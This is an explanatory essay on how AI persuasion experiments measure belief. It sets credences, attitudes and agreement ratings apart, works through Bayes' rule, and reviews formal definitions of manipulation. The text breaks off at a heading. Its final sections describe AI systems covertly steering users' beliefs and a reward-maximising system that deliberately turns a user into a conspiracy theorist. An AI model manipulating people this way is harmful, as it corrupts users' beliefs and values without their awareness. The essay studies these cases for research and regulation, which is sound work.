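# Credences and attitudes as the measure of belief in AI persuasion research

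## The measured belief in an AI persuasion experiment

An AI persuasion experiment tests whether a conversation with a large language model (LLM), the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes people's views. Participants state their view on an issue, exchange messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then state their view again. Researchers have run such experiments on political issues, conspiracy theories, investment choices and food supplements. The results matter to regulators and AI developers. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use of AI. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) point out in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits providers of the most capable models to assessing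 harmful manipulation.

A separate line of work tries to define manipulation exactly. Many formal definitions treat a person's belief as a credence, a degree of confidence that a statement is true, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Evidence should then move the credence by a definite amount, and a persuader who moves it further has done something other than inform. To apply such a definition to an experiment, a researcher has to know whether the participants' answers are credences, but participants were usually asked how much they agreed with a statement, not how likely it was to be true.

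### From the first rating to the treatment effect

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, often on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Researchers then randomly assign them to talk with a persuasive chatbot (the treatment group) or do something else (the control group). The conversation is short, lasting nine minutes on average in the experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Immediately afterwards, everyone rates the same statement again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's mean second rating minus the control group's, measured in points on the scale.

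Suppose the treatment group's average rises from 50 before the conversation to 62 after it, while the control group's rises from 50 to 52. The effect is the difference between the two rises, which is 10 points. The control group's two-point rise could come from seeing the question twice or from chance, and whatever caused it presumably affected the treatment group too.

The meaning of the 10 points depends on what the control group does. Many researchers have it talk to a chatbot too, but about a harmless subject. Control participants talked about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, and about travel in *DeliberationBench* (2026). Half of the topics in *DeliberationBench* concerned relations between people and chatbots, so merely using a chatbot could have changed participants' views on them. The travel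 conversation allowed the researchers to subtract that influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group one-sided information cards instead. An effect of zero against that baseline would mean that the chatbot persuaded people about as well as the cards did, so it could still have persuaded them a good deal.

The reasoning behind the subtraction is easiest to see in the notation of potential outcomes. Each participant *i* has two possible second ratings: Yᵢ(1), the mark after a persuasive conversation, and Yᵢ(0), the mark after the control activity. Nobody can observe both. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between them:

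τ = E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Because assignment to the persuasive chatbot is random, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and the difference between their mean ratings is an unbiased estimate of τ. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove this for the simplest case, where each person receives one treatment and gives one rating after it. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, list the assumptions: the randomisation has worked, one participant's assignment does not affect another's answers, and people do not drop out of the two groups at different rates or for different reasons. The last assumption needs some care when the chatbot argues with participants, because those who most dislike being contradicted may quit, and those who remain in the treatment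 group will then look more persuadable than the people who started.

The first rating mainly makes the estimate more precise; the causal claim does not depend on it. People differ far more from one another than a short conversation changes any of them, and adjusting for where each person started can remove most of that variation. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, this adjustment reduces the variance of the estimate to about 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of its former size. According to Jordan and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires around 1,000 participants with a single rating, and between 200 and 600 with two. In some studies the first rating also determines which side the chatbot takes. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot argues for the statement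 if the participant's first rating is 50 or lower, and against it otherwise.

Survey researchers long avoided asking the same question twice. They feared that the first answer would put the topic in people's minds, that participants would want to appear consistent, or that they would guess the study's purpose and give the answers the researchers wanted. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking once with asking twice in six studies and found mostly the same results. Jordan and colleagues, in six experiments with 13,163 respondents, found that asking twice made effects slightly but consistently smaller, and still recommended it for most purposes. None of their experiments involved a chatbot, but if the finding carries over, published effects of AI persuasion are slightly too small.

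The design can establish that a conversation raised the average mark, but not how much it changed any particular participant. An average effect of 10 points appears both when everyone moves by 10 and when one person in five moves by 50 and the rest don't move. Random assignment also doesn't show what a mark means. It justifies attributing the difference between 52 and 62 to the conversation, whether the scale recorded confidence, liking, or willingness to say yes to a researcher.

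Reports of these experiments nevertheless tend to call the result "belief change", whatever participants were asked. Hackenburg and colleagues use "opinion", "attitude" and "belief change" for movements on a single agreement scale. Moore and colleagues ask participants how much they agree with a proposition and call the answer their belief. Akbulut and colleagues count a change of "preference" as belief change, and one of their measures is the share of a sum of money that a participant would put into a particular fund. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) treats even policy support, behavioural intentions and rates of compliance as proxies for an underlying change of belief.

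The loose label does little harm for many purposes. A researcher who wants to know which of two chatbots raises agreement more can ask both groups of participants the same question and compare their answers, without a theory of what agreement is. The label becomes a problem when someone asks whether participants moved by the right amount.

### Fifteen points on two statements

A city is deciding whether to build a tram line. A resident takes part in an experiment and rates two statements:

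- Statement A: "The tram line will cut car traffic by at least 10% within two years."
- Statement B: "The city should build the tram line."

She marks 60 for each, talks with a chatbot that argues for the tram, and then marks 75 for each. Suppose the conversation caused the whole shift. What has changed in each case?

Statement A is a prediction. The city can check it against traffic counts two years after the line opens, so it makes sense to ask how probable the resident thinks it is. But she was asked how far she agreed, and her move from 60 to 75 could have several explanations. Her credence may have risen from 0.60 to 0.75. Or she may have thought the prediction very likely all along and chosen 60 because she had no strong feelings about trams; the chatbot has since made her keener on the project, and she now agrees more strongly with anything said in its favour. Or the chatbot may have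 persuaded her that 10% is a modest target, so that she reads the statement differently.

Statement B is a recommendation, so no traffic count can show that it was right. The natural reading is that the resident's attitude, her favourable or unfavourable evaluation of the project, has improved. The chatbot may have made her more confident of statement A, or told her that the line will cost less than she had assumed. It may have made her care more about clean air without changing her view of the facts, or it may simply have been pleasant to talk to. Only in the first two cases did a credence in a factual statement change, and even then her mark for B is not that credence, because she could be nearly certain that the tram will cut traffic and still think it a poor use of the money.

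An experimenter who averaged such answers over many residents could report 15 points of belief change for both statements.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The formal definitions rely on Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a credence in the light of evidence. Write H for a statement, ¬H for its denial and E for a piece of evidence. In its usual form the rule gives the new credence as

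P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true. The same formula holds for ¬H. Dividing the first version by the second removes P(E), which is usually the hardest part to estimate, and leaves

P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

A credence p has odds p/(1 − p), so a credence of 0.5 has odds of 1 and a credence of 0.8 has odds of 4. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false.

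Suppose the resident starts with a credence of 0.5 in statement A, and the chatbot shows her a traffic study from a similar city. Suppose a study this favourable would turn up with probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so her odds go from 1 to 1 × 3 = 3, which corresponds to a credence of 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.

Evidence of the same strength can shift a probability by a different amount when the starting probability is different. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a patient whose odds of being sick are 1 to 4, and a test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio is again 3. A positive result changes the odds to 3 to 4, which raises the probability of illness from 0.20 to about 0.43.

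Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the log-odds of any credence.

| Credence before | Odds before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Credence after | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.85 | 0.14 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.29 | 0.43 | 23 |
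| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 | 2.48 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 | 4.04 | 0.98 | 3 |

Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* explains that the probability scale compresses differences near its two ends, while the log-odds scale does not. Equal shifts in percentage points can therefore require very unequal evidence. A 15-point shift takes a likelihood ratio of 2 from 0.60 to 0.75, 4.75 from 0.80 to 0.95, and almost 19 from 0.84 to 0.99. A difference in mean ratings does not reflect where on the scale people moved, so even if every rating were a credence, an average effect of 10 points would not determine how strong participants found the evidence.

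How far a resident's belief should move also depends on what counts as the evidence. A chatbot instructed to praise the tram will say something favourable whether or not the line will cut traffic, so the fact that it did has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's belief. The traffic study it cites may deserve more weight, provided the resident has reason to think that the study exists and that the chatbot did not leave out five less favourable ones. The likelihood ratio of a second piece of evidence has to take the first as given, so two newspaper articles about the same study do not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

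### The mark and the model

One way to judge the chatbot's conduct is to compare the resident's credence after the conversation with the rational benchmark, which is the credence she would reach by updating correctly on the evidence she was given. Suppose the evidence on statement A deserved a likelihood ratio of 3. The experiment provides two marks, 60 and 75.

If a mark of 60 means a credence of 0.60, her odds were 1.5 and should have risen to 4.5, a credence of about 0.82. She stopped at 0.75, so she moved less than the evidence warranted. But she may use the scale differently. If she marks 60 for a toss-up and 75 for a credence of 0.75, she went from 0.5 to 0.75, exactly as the evidence warranted. If she marks 60 for a toss-up but 75 when she is 90% sure, her odds rose from 1 to 9 when the evidence warranted a rise only to 3, and a definition that equates manipulation with pushing people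 beyond their evidence would count the conversation as manipulative. The experiment did not measure her reporting function, the rule by which she turns an inner state into a mark on the scale, so the marks alone can't show which of these three cases occurred.

Researchers sometimes assume that answers about agreement express probabilities. Moore and colleagues model the persuaded person with a Bayesian network, a set of connected statements that each carry a probability, and compare changes in those probabilities with their participants' answers about agreement. That may be a reasonable way to imitate how answers change during a conversation. But judging whether the participants changed their minds by the right amount would require evidence that their answers behave like probabilities.

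The calculation cannot be done for statement B. A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the evidence if the statement is true with its probability if the statement is false, and nobody has specified what would make it true that the city should build the line. A researcher could replace B with a factual statement, for instance that the line's benefits will exceed its costs by some agreed method of accounting, and calculate a benchmark for that. But the resident's 60 and 75 could not be compared with that benchmark, because she gave them for B.

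## Agreement, attitude and credence defined and told apart

Many experimenters would call both of the tram resident's marks her beliefs, but psychologists who study belief usually use the word more narrowly. In *Belief Formation, Organization, and Change*, Wyer and Albarracín (2005) write that researchers typically think of beliefs as estimates of likelihood, which are related to attitudes and opinions but not the same as them. Such an estimate is a credence. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so philosophers who wanted to define the idea exactly asked what a person with a given credence would do.

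### Credence as a betting price

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently proposed in the 1920s and 1930s that a person's credence can be measured by how she would bet. In de Finetti's version, which is simpler, the resident considers a ticket that pays €100 if statement A turns out true (the tram cuts car traffic by at least 10% within two years) and nothing if it doesn't. If she is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at €60, her credence in A is 0.60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the general rule that a person's degree of belief in E is p if and only if she would buy or sell, for p units, a bet that pays 1 unit if E is true and 0 otherwise.

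The betting account also gives a reason why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose the resident sets these prices on €100 tickets: €40 for a fall in traffic of at least 10%, €30 for a fall of between 10% and 20%, and €20 for a fall of more than 20%. The second and third cases together make up the first, so their prices should add up to €40, but they come to €50. Someone can buy the first ticket from her for €40 and sell her the other two for €50. She then loses €10 whatever happens to traffic. If it falls by at least 10%, she collects €100 on one ticket and pays out €100 on another. Otherwise, no ticket pays.

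A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one. That alone would not show that the rules are worth following, because people who follow them might be equally vulnerable. But in 1955 John Kemeny proved that no Dutch book can be made against someone whose credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules.

A betting price can differ from the confidence behind it. The resident may refuse to bet, or she may buy only below €50 and sell only above €70, in which case she has no single price. She may dislike gambling, or enjoy it. A sum of €100 may also matter more to her than to a rich neighbour. De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small for this reason, but Ramsey pointed out that people may not bother about trifles. The bet can also affect the outcome. For example, someone who stakes a large sum on sleeping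 well tonight may lie awake because of it. The prize may also be worth less if the bet is won. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a man in Britain who bet, during the solar eclipse of 1999, that the world would end. Winning would have entitled him to a million pounds, but he could not have spent it. The tram bet has a milder version of this problem. A resident who dreads traffic might bet against statement A as insurance, so that she gets some money if the roads stay full, and she would then look more pessimistic than she is.

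Ramsey had a way round some of these difficulties. He began with a statement whose truth the person doesn't care about, such as the result of a coin toss. Suppose she prefers a concert to a film. If she is indifferent between "concert if heads, film if tails" and "film if heads, concert if tails", then her credence in heads is 1/2. With an even chance available, an investigator can find prizes that lie halfway between others in her estimation, and so build a scale *u* of how much she values things. Now suppose she is indifferent between a middling prize M for certain and a gamble that gives her the best prize, B, if statement X is true and the worst, W, if it is false. The two options must be worth the same to her:

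u(M) = P(X) × u(B) + (1 − P(X)) × u(W)

Solving for her credence gives

P(X) = [u(M) − u(W)] / [u(B) − u(W)]

If the three prizes are worth 6, 10 and 0 to her, her credence in X is 0.6. Because the method measures prizes by their value to her, it no longer matters that people value money differently. The method still assumes that her choices follow from her beliefs and desires in one particular way. Critics imagine a monk who has beliefs but no preferences, so no offer could reveal his credences. Defenders reply that even he would prefer truth to falsehood.

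Scholars disagree about how literally the founders took the betting definition. Commentators commonly read de Finetti as defining credence by betting behaviour, but *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* contests this reading. Ramsey revised his view in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript of 1929, where he treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, and no longer as a psychological quantity. For research on persuasion, it seems safest to keep confidence separate from the betting price and to treat the price as a measurement of confidence that various influences can distort.

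Whatever the prizes, a bet needs an outcome that both sides can check, so nobody could settle a ticket on statement B, that the city should build the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* concludes only that the betting account is incomplete for unverifiable statements. A person may have a credence in such a statement even though no bet can elicit it. The section "Statements that no outcome will settle" discusses this possibility.

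### Attitude as a sum of beliefs and values

*The Psychology of Attitudes*, a 1993 textbook by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, defines an attitude as a psychological tendency that a person expresses by evaluating something with some degree of favour or disfavour. This became the standard definition. A person can have an attitude to a tram line, a candidate or a brand of coffee, none of which is true or false. Two residents can therefore agree on every fact about the tram line and still differ in their attitudes to it.

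Attitudes and credences are connected all the same, and Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen proposed a formula for the connection. A person associates the object with various consequences or features. For each one, *b* is the strength of her belief that the object has it, and *e* is her evaluation of it. Her attitude is the sum of the products:

attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

If *b* runs from 0 to 1, it is a credence. Suppose the resident thinks about two consequences of the tram. She gives traffic relief a credence of 0.5 and a value of +2, and a higher local tax a credence of 0.8 and a value of −1. Her attitude is 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.2, so she is slightly in favour. After she talks with the chatbot, her attitude rises to 0.7. The table shows four ways this could have happened.

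| What the conversation changed | Calculation | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Her credence in traffic relief, from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 | 0.7 |
| The value she puts on traffic relief, from +2 to +3 | 0.5 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 | 0.7 |
| Her credence in the higher tax, from 0.8 to 0.3 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 | 0.7 |
| What she has in mind: she now also considers quieter streets (credence 0.5, value +1) | 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.7 |

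A researcher who sees only the attitude score can't tell these changes apart. The difference matters for the rational benchmark because the traffic study justified her move from 0.5 to 0.75, but a likelihood ratio can't determine how much she should value an empty road. In the last row, she may not have changed her mind at all, since she may have expected quieter streets all along without thinking of them when she gave her first rating. To separate the possibilities, the researcher has to ask her for each credence and each value before and after the conversation.

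Even then, the result depends on where the value scale has its zero. If the researcher adds 4 to each value, so that the scale runs from 1 to 7 instead of −3 to +3, the resident's starting score becomes 0.5 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4. Raising her credence in traffic relief to 0.75 now takes the score to 6.9, while raising its value by one point takes it only to 5.9. The same two changes had equal effects on the original scale, and only the numbering of the scale is different. The formula makes sense only if zero means that she is indifferent to the consequence.

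Whether people add up their beliefs like this is an empirical question. In *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence*, Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025) write that attitudes to vaccination often stem from the sum of people's beliefs about vaccines. They add that psychologists do not fully understand how a particular belief leads to behaviour. Attitudes can also influence beliefs. For example, a resident who has always loved trams may conclude that this one will cut traffic.

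### Arguments against focal and distal beliefs

The formula helps to explain why, in fact-checking research, corrections reliably change what people believe but usually have little effect on their attitudes. *Facts move beliefs and arguments move attitudes*, an April 2026 conference paper about criminal justice, fits this pattern. Corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate, but the inferences that the researchers also tested rarely shifted policy preferences.

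Liu, Velez and Clifford (2025), in *When Information Affects Attitudes*, suspected that many corrections target beliefs that people's attitudes don't depend on. They used large language models to elicit from each participant a deeply held attitude and a "focal belief" that the participant described as central to it. They then randomly assigned participants to receive a factual argument, written by a language model, against their focal belief; an argument against a "distal belief", which was relevant to the attitude but which the participant hadn't mentioned; or a placebo. They ran the experiment on two large online convenience samples.

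Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the effect lasted at least a week (ten days, according to the later abstract on Liu's website). However, attitudes changed more, and more durably, when the argument addressed the focal belief. We would expect this if a change in a belief affects the attitude in proportion to the value attached to that belief. Suppose the resident's focal belief is traffic relief, with a value of +2, and a distal belief is that a local firm will build the carriages, with a value of +0.2. An argument that lowers her credence by 0.25 would lower her attitude by 0.5 if it targets the focal belief and by 0.05 if it targets the distal one.

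Attacking focal beliefs changed participants' attitudes more than attacking beliefs they never mentioned. This would be unexpected if focal beliefs were only reasons people made up for attitudes they already had, although the Columbia Data Science Institute's announcement of a talk on the same work, *Beyond Belief Change* (2026), describes them as the beliefs people use to justify their attitudes. The experiment is weaker evidence of how the arguments changed attitudes. Liu, Velez and Clifford randomly assigned arguments, and an argument against a focal belief may also have changed how much participants valued the consequence it concerned, or made them think of new consequences.

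Some researchers on AI persuasion already measure belief and attitude separately. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory and had some of them discuss it with a model instructed to debunk it. They tested whether the conversation reduced belief in the theory, which it did substantially, and whether it improved attitudes towards Jews. A single question about agreement could not have distinguished participants who stopped believing the theory but remained prejudiced from those who also became less prejudiced.

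### What an agreement rating can express

Credences and attitudes are states of a person, while an agreement rating is a mark she makes on a scale after reading a statement. The mark may reflect her credence or attitude, but also how settled her view is, how much the subject matters to her, or which side she supports. The table shows how five residents might each arrive at a rating of 75 for statement A, the traffic prediction.

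| What the mark expresses | How the resident arrives at 75 | A more direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | She thinks the prediction has a 75% chance of coming true | How likely is this? |
| Evaluation | She likes the tram and welcomes any good news about it | How favourable are you to the tram line? |
| Certainty | She leans towards yes and doesn't expect to change her mind | How sure are you of your opinion? |
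| Importance | She leans towards yes and cares a great deal about traffic, so she answers emphatically | How much does this issue matter to you? |
| Group loyalty | Her party campaigns for the tram | Which side are you on? |

Certainty in this sense differs from high credence. Someone who has examined a coin and found nothing wrong with it can be quite sure that 0.5 is the right credence in heads. Most real marks probably mix several of these things, and the mixture may change during an experiment.

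Psychologists used agreement scales to measure different kinds of "beliefs" long before chatbots. McGuire (1961) had participants mark their belief in four health statements on a 15-point scale from "Definitely disagree" to "Definitely agree". Three were recommendations, such as that everyone should get a chest X-ray each year to detect tuberculosis early. The fourth was a claim that the effects of penicillin had almost without exception been of great benefit to mankind. A participant who doubted that X-rays catch tuberculosis early could mark the same level of disagreement with the X-ray statement as one who thought yearly visits were too much trouble.

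The practice continued in computational work. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), participants answered questions such as "Should the death penalty be allowed?" on a slider from −5 to 5 labelled "Yes", "No" and "Neutral", and the researchers computed "belief change" from the differences in their answers. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, defines belief change as a shift in what participants accept as true or in how strongly they agree with a statement. This definition makes it easier to group studies together, but it combines a state of mind, accepting something as true, with a way of answering questions, rating agreement.

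### All-or-nothing belief

In everyday speech, people mostly either believe something or don't. One natural way to relate this to credences is the threshold view, on which a person believes a statement if her credence in it is high enough, say at least 0.99. The lottery problem makes this view awkward. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, the credence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.999, so a person should believe of each ticket that it will lose. If she may also combine her beliefs, she should believe that all of them will lose, although she knows that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help unless it is raised to 1, because a larger lottery brings the problem back.

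Some philosophers conclude that people who believe each of several claims may not always be entitled to believe all of them together, and others that believing something takes more than a high credence. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, however, it is coherent to have a credence of 0.999 that each ticket will lose and a credence of 0 that all will lose.

Persuasion researchers use a threshold when they count believers. The 2024 survey cites an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which 43.5% of people who read a propaganda article written by GPT-3 agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of those who hadn't read it. These percentages are shares of people, so we can infer little from them about how confident anyone was. If agreeing meant having a credence above 0.5, a 19-point gain could come from 19% of readers moving from 0.49 to 0.51, which would raise the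 average credence by less than half a percentage point. Someone who moved from 0.55 to 0.95 would not change the count.

### Cases that pull the measures apart

Two people mark 50 for statement A. The first has never thought about trams and traffic. The second has read ten studies, five on each side, and finds the two sides equally convincing. Both may have a credence of 0.5, but the first might be better described as having no credence, because she would buy the €100 ticket only below €30 and sell it only above €70. People asked for probabilities sometimes write 50% to mean "no idea", a habit covered in "How people answer probability questions in practice".

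The midpoint is just as ambiguous for statement B. One resident doesn't care about any of the tram's consequences, so every value in her sum is 0, and so is her attitude. Another is almost sure that the line will relieve traffic, which she values at +3, and equally sure that it will destroy a row of trees, which she values at −3. Her attitude is 0.9 × 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. Both might choose "Neutral" on a slider, but only the second is torn, and a chatbot that told her the trees would be spared could make her a firm supporter.

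A credence can also stay the same while the evidence behind it grows. Suppose a resident starts with no idea what share of comparable tram lines cut traffic by 10%, and treats every share from none to all as equally likely. If she then learns that *s* out of *n* lines did so, her credence that the next one will is (s + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. Five successes in ten lines give a credence of 6/12, or 0.5, and fifty in a hundred give 51/102, also 0.5. But new evidence moves the second credence less. If ten more lines all succeed, the first rises to 16/22, or about 0.73, and the second to 61/112, or about 0.54.

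A single credence in statement A therefore doesn't show how much information it rests on. A researcher could find this out by asking a resident for her other credences, such as how probable she would find A if ten more lines succeeded. This matters for interpreting small effects, because a chatbot that took her fairly through ninety more cases, half of them favourable, would have taught her a great deal and produced a persuasive effect of zero.

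In a third kind of case, a person is sure of a fact and indifferent to it. A resident who works from home and never goes out at rush hour may have a credence of 0.99 that the tram will cut traffic and value that result at 0, so it contributes 0.99 × 0 = 0 to her attitude. Asked how far she agrees with statement A, she might mark 99 because she is sure, or something near the middle because she doesn't care. Her betting price would be unusually easy to interpret, because she has no stake in whether A is true, just as Ramsey had none in the coin toss. Confidence is harder to separate from desire in people who do care, and experimenters on political persuasion often choose issues because people care about them.

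### Sincerity, coherence and calibration

Even if a researcher asks for probabilities instead of agreement, the answers can be good or bad in several independent ways. A report is sincere if it matches the person's actual credence. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. A set of reports is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the statements assigned them turn out true.

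The resident who priced the three traffic tickets at €40, €30 and €20 may have been sincere, but her credences were incoherent. An employee of the tram company who privately gives statement A a credence of 0.6, but reports 0.9 for A and 0.1 for its denial, is giving coherent but insincere reports. Reports can also be insincere but calibrated. Someone who is 90% sure of each of a hundred statements might say 70% to seem modest, and 70 of the statements might turn out to be true.

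A person's credences can be coherent and still fit the facts badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that orthodox Bayesians in de Finetti's tradition require only that people obey the probability rules and update on evidence by conditioning, so they must accept some wildly eccentric opinions as rational if the starting credences were eccentric enough. Drawing on Timothy Williamson's work, it also distinguishes a person's credence in a statement from the statement's probability on the evidence. Everyone may be irrationally certain of something even when the evidence is strongly against it. The rational benchmark is also a probability relative to evidence, although some philosophers doubt that evidence alone fixes a single number.

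Calibration depends on the facts, but only over many statements. Suppose a person gives each of 100 statements a probability of 70%. If about 70 turn out true, she is calibrated at that level. If only 50 do, she was overconfident, and if 90 do, she was underconfident. If each statement really had a 70% chance and the outcomes were independent, the number of true ones would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so anything from 61 to 79 would be unremarkable. The outcomes have to be reasonably independent because a single strike could make a hundred predictions about the same tram line fail.

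A person can be calibrated while knowing little about the individual statements. Someone who has heard that 70 of the 100 statements on a list are true can say 70% for each one and be perfectly calibrated. A second person who says 80% for each true statement and 60% for each false one is closer to the truth on every statement. But her calibration is worse, because all the statements she rated at 80% were true and none of those she rated at 60% were. The philosopher James Joyce raised this objection to calibration as a measure of how good a person's credences are.

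Most persuasion experiments could not test calibration even if they asked for probabilities, because each participant rates only one statement or a few. Pooling participants doesn't help if they all rate the same statement. If a hundred residents each give statement A a probability of 70%, the share who rated a true statement will be either 0% or 100% two years after the line opens.

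## What formal definitions of manipulation require as input

An experimenter who wants to know whether a chatbot manipulated the tram resident has to choose a definition of manipulation, and the choice determines what to measure. Definitions that compare her change of mind with the evidence she received need her credences. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Manipulation differs from legitimate persuasion in changing a person's mind by more than the evidence warranted.
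2. Bayes' rule states how much change the evidence warranted.
3. Bayes' rule takes probabilities as its input.

If all three are true, anyone who applies such a definition needs to know the resident's credence before and after the conversation. The section "Converting agreement ratings into probabilities" covers whether agreement ratings can substitute for credences.

Suppose the resident's credence in statement A, the traffic prediction, rises from 0.5 to 0.90 on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The rational benchmark is 0.75, so her credence is 15 percentage points too high. Only a ratio of 9 would have justified her move, so she treated the evidence as three times as strong as it was. On the log-odds scale she moved by 2.20, twice the warranted 1.10. A neighbour who started at 0.20 and made the same threefold error would end at 0.69 instead of 0.43, an excess of 26 points. A definition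 that limits the excess therefore has to specify a scale. The likelihood ratio seems the natural choice because it gives both residents the same error.

The chatbot may not be responsible for all of the excess, because the resident may overreact to traffic studies no matter who presents them. An experimenter could check this by giving similar residents a neutral summary of the same evidence. If those residents ended with a credence of 0.85, their odds would be about 5.7, and the chatbot's style of argument would account only for the remaining factor of about 1.6.

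### Definitions that need no measure of belief

Many accounts of manipulation don't mention evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* sorts them into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery or as pressure. In one example, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He could exaggerate the advantages of his proposal, which would work by raising her credences too far. Or he could make clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she refuses. If Tonya judges accurately how likely he is to carry out this threat, her credences will match the rational benchmark, but most people would still call the tactic manipulative.

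In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that definitions of manipulation draw on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They call these axes because a definition may use only some of them.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph that connects the system's decisions, the relevant features of the world and the quantity that training maximises. If a path leads from the decisions to that quantity through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to influence those beliefs. Drawing the graph requires knowledge of the training process but no measurements of users. However, a system may never act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training to learn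 how.

Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One test they discuss, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, is roughly whether the system performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better. This test requires the system's probabilities and utilities, not the user's. These are hard to obtain because researchers can't easily read a language model's representation of the world.

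Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. An experimenter could ask participants whether they noticed the influence, but they may be mistaken, and the question may prompt them to say yes. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), covertness is a good proxy for manipulation on average, although relying on it can backfire. Nagging and guilt trips are counterexamples, since their targets almost always notice them.

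Harm depends on outcomes. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a measure of her welfare and an estimate of what would have happened without the action. Her state before the conversation is a poor baseline because people change anyway, and some changes are good for them, as when a news service keeps them informed. A researcher needs to measure her credences only if the harm in question is a false belief.

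Researchers who define manipulation by covertness may still measure belief to find out whether the manipulation worked. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. It then uses the shift in users' beliefs to test whether a warning about manipulative tactics protects them. The test requires a measure that responds to the chatbot's influence in the same way with and without the warning. Because the hidden objective already makes the chatbot manipulative under the paper's definition, the test doesn't require a rational benchmark.

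A chatbot can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a person by a reward function, which assigns a value to each thing an AI system might do and depends on the person's state of mind. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy theories and values the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the values Bob assigns at the time of each action will convert him whenever it plans for more than two rounds, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

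To call this manipulation, we have to know what Bob values before and after, and decide whether the earlier or later Bob should judge the change. We can't do either with a likelihood ratio. Even the full mathematics may not tell us which Bob should judge, since the same structure can describe influence that seems welcome in a different story.

### Belief without a single probability

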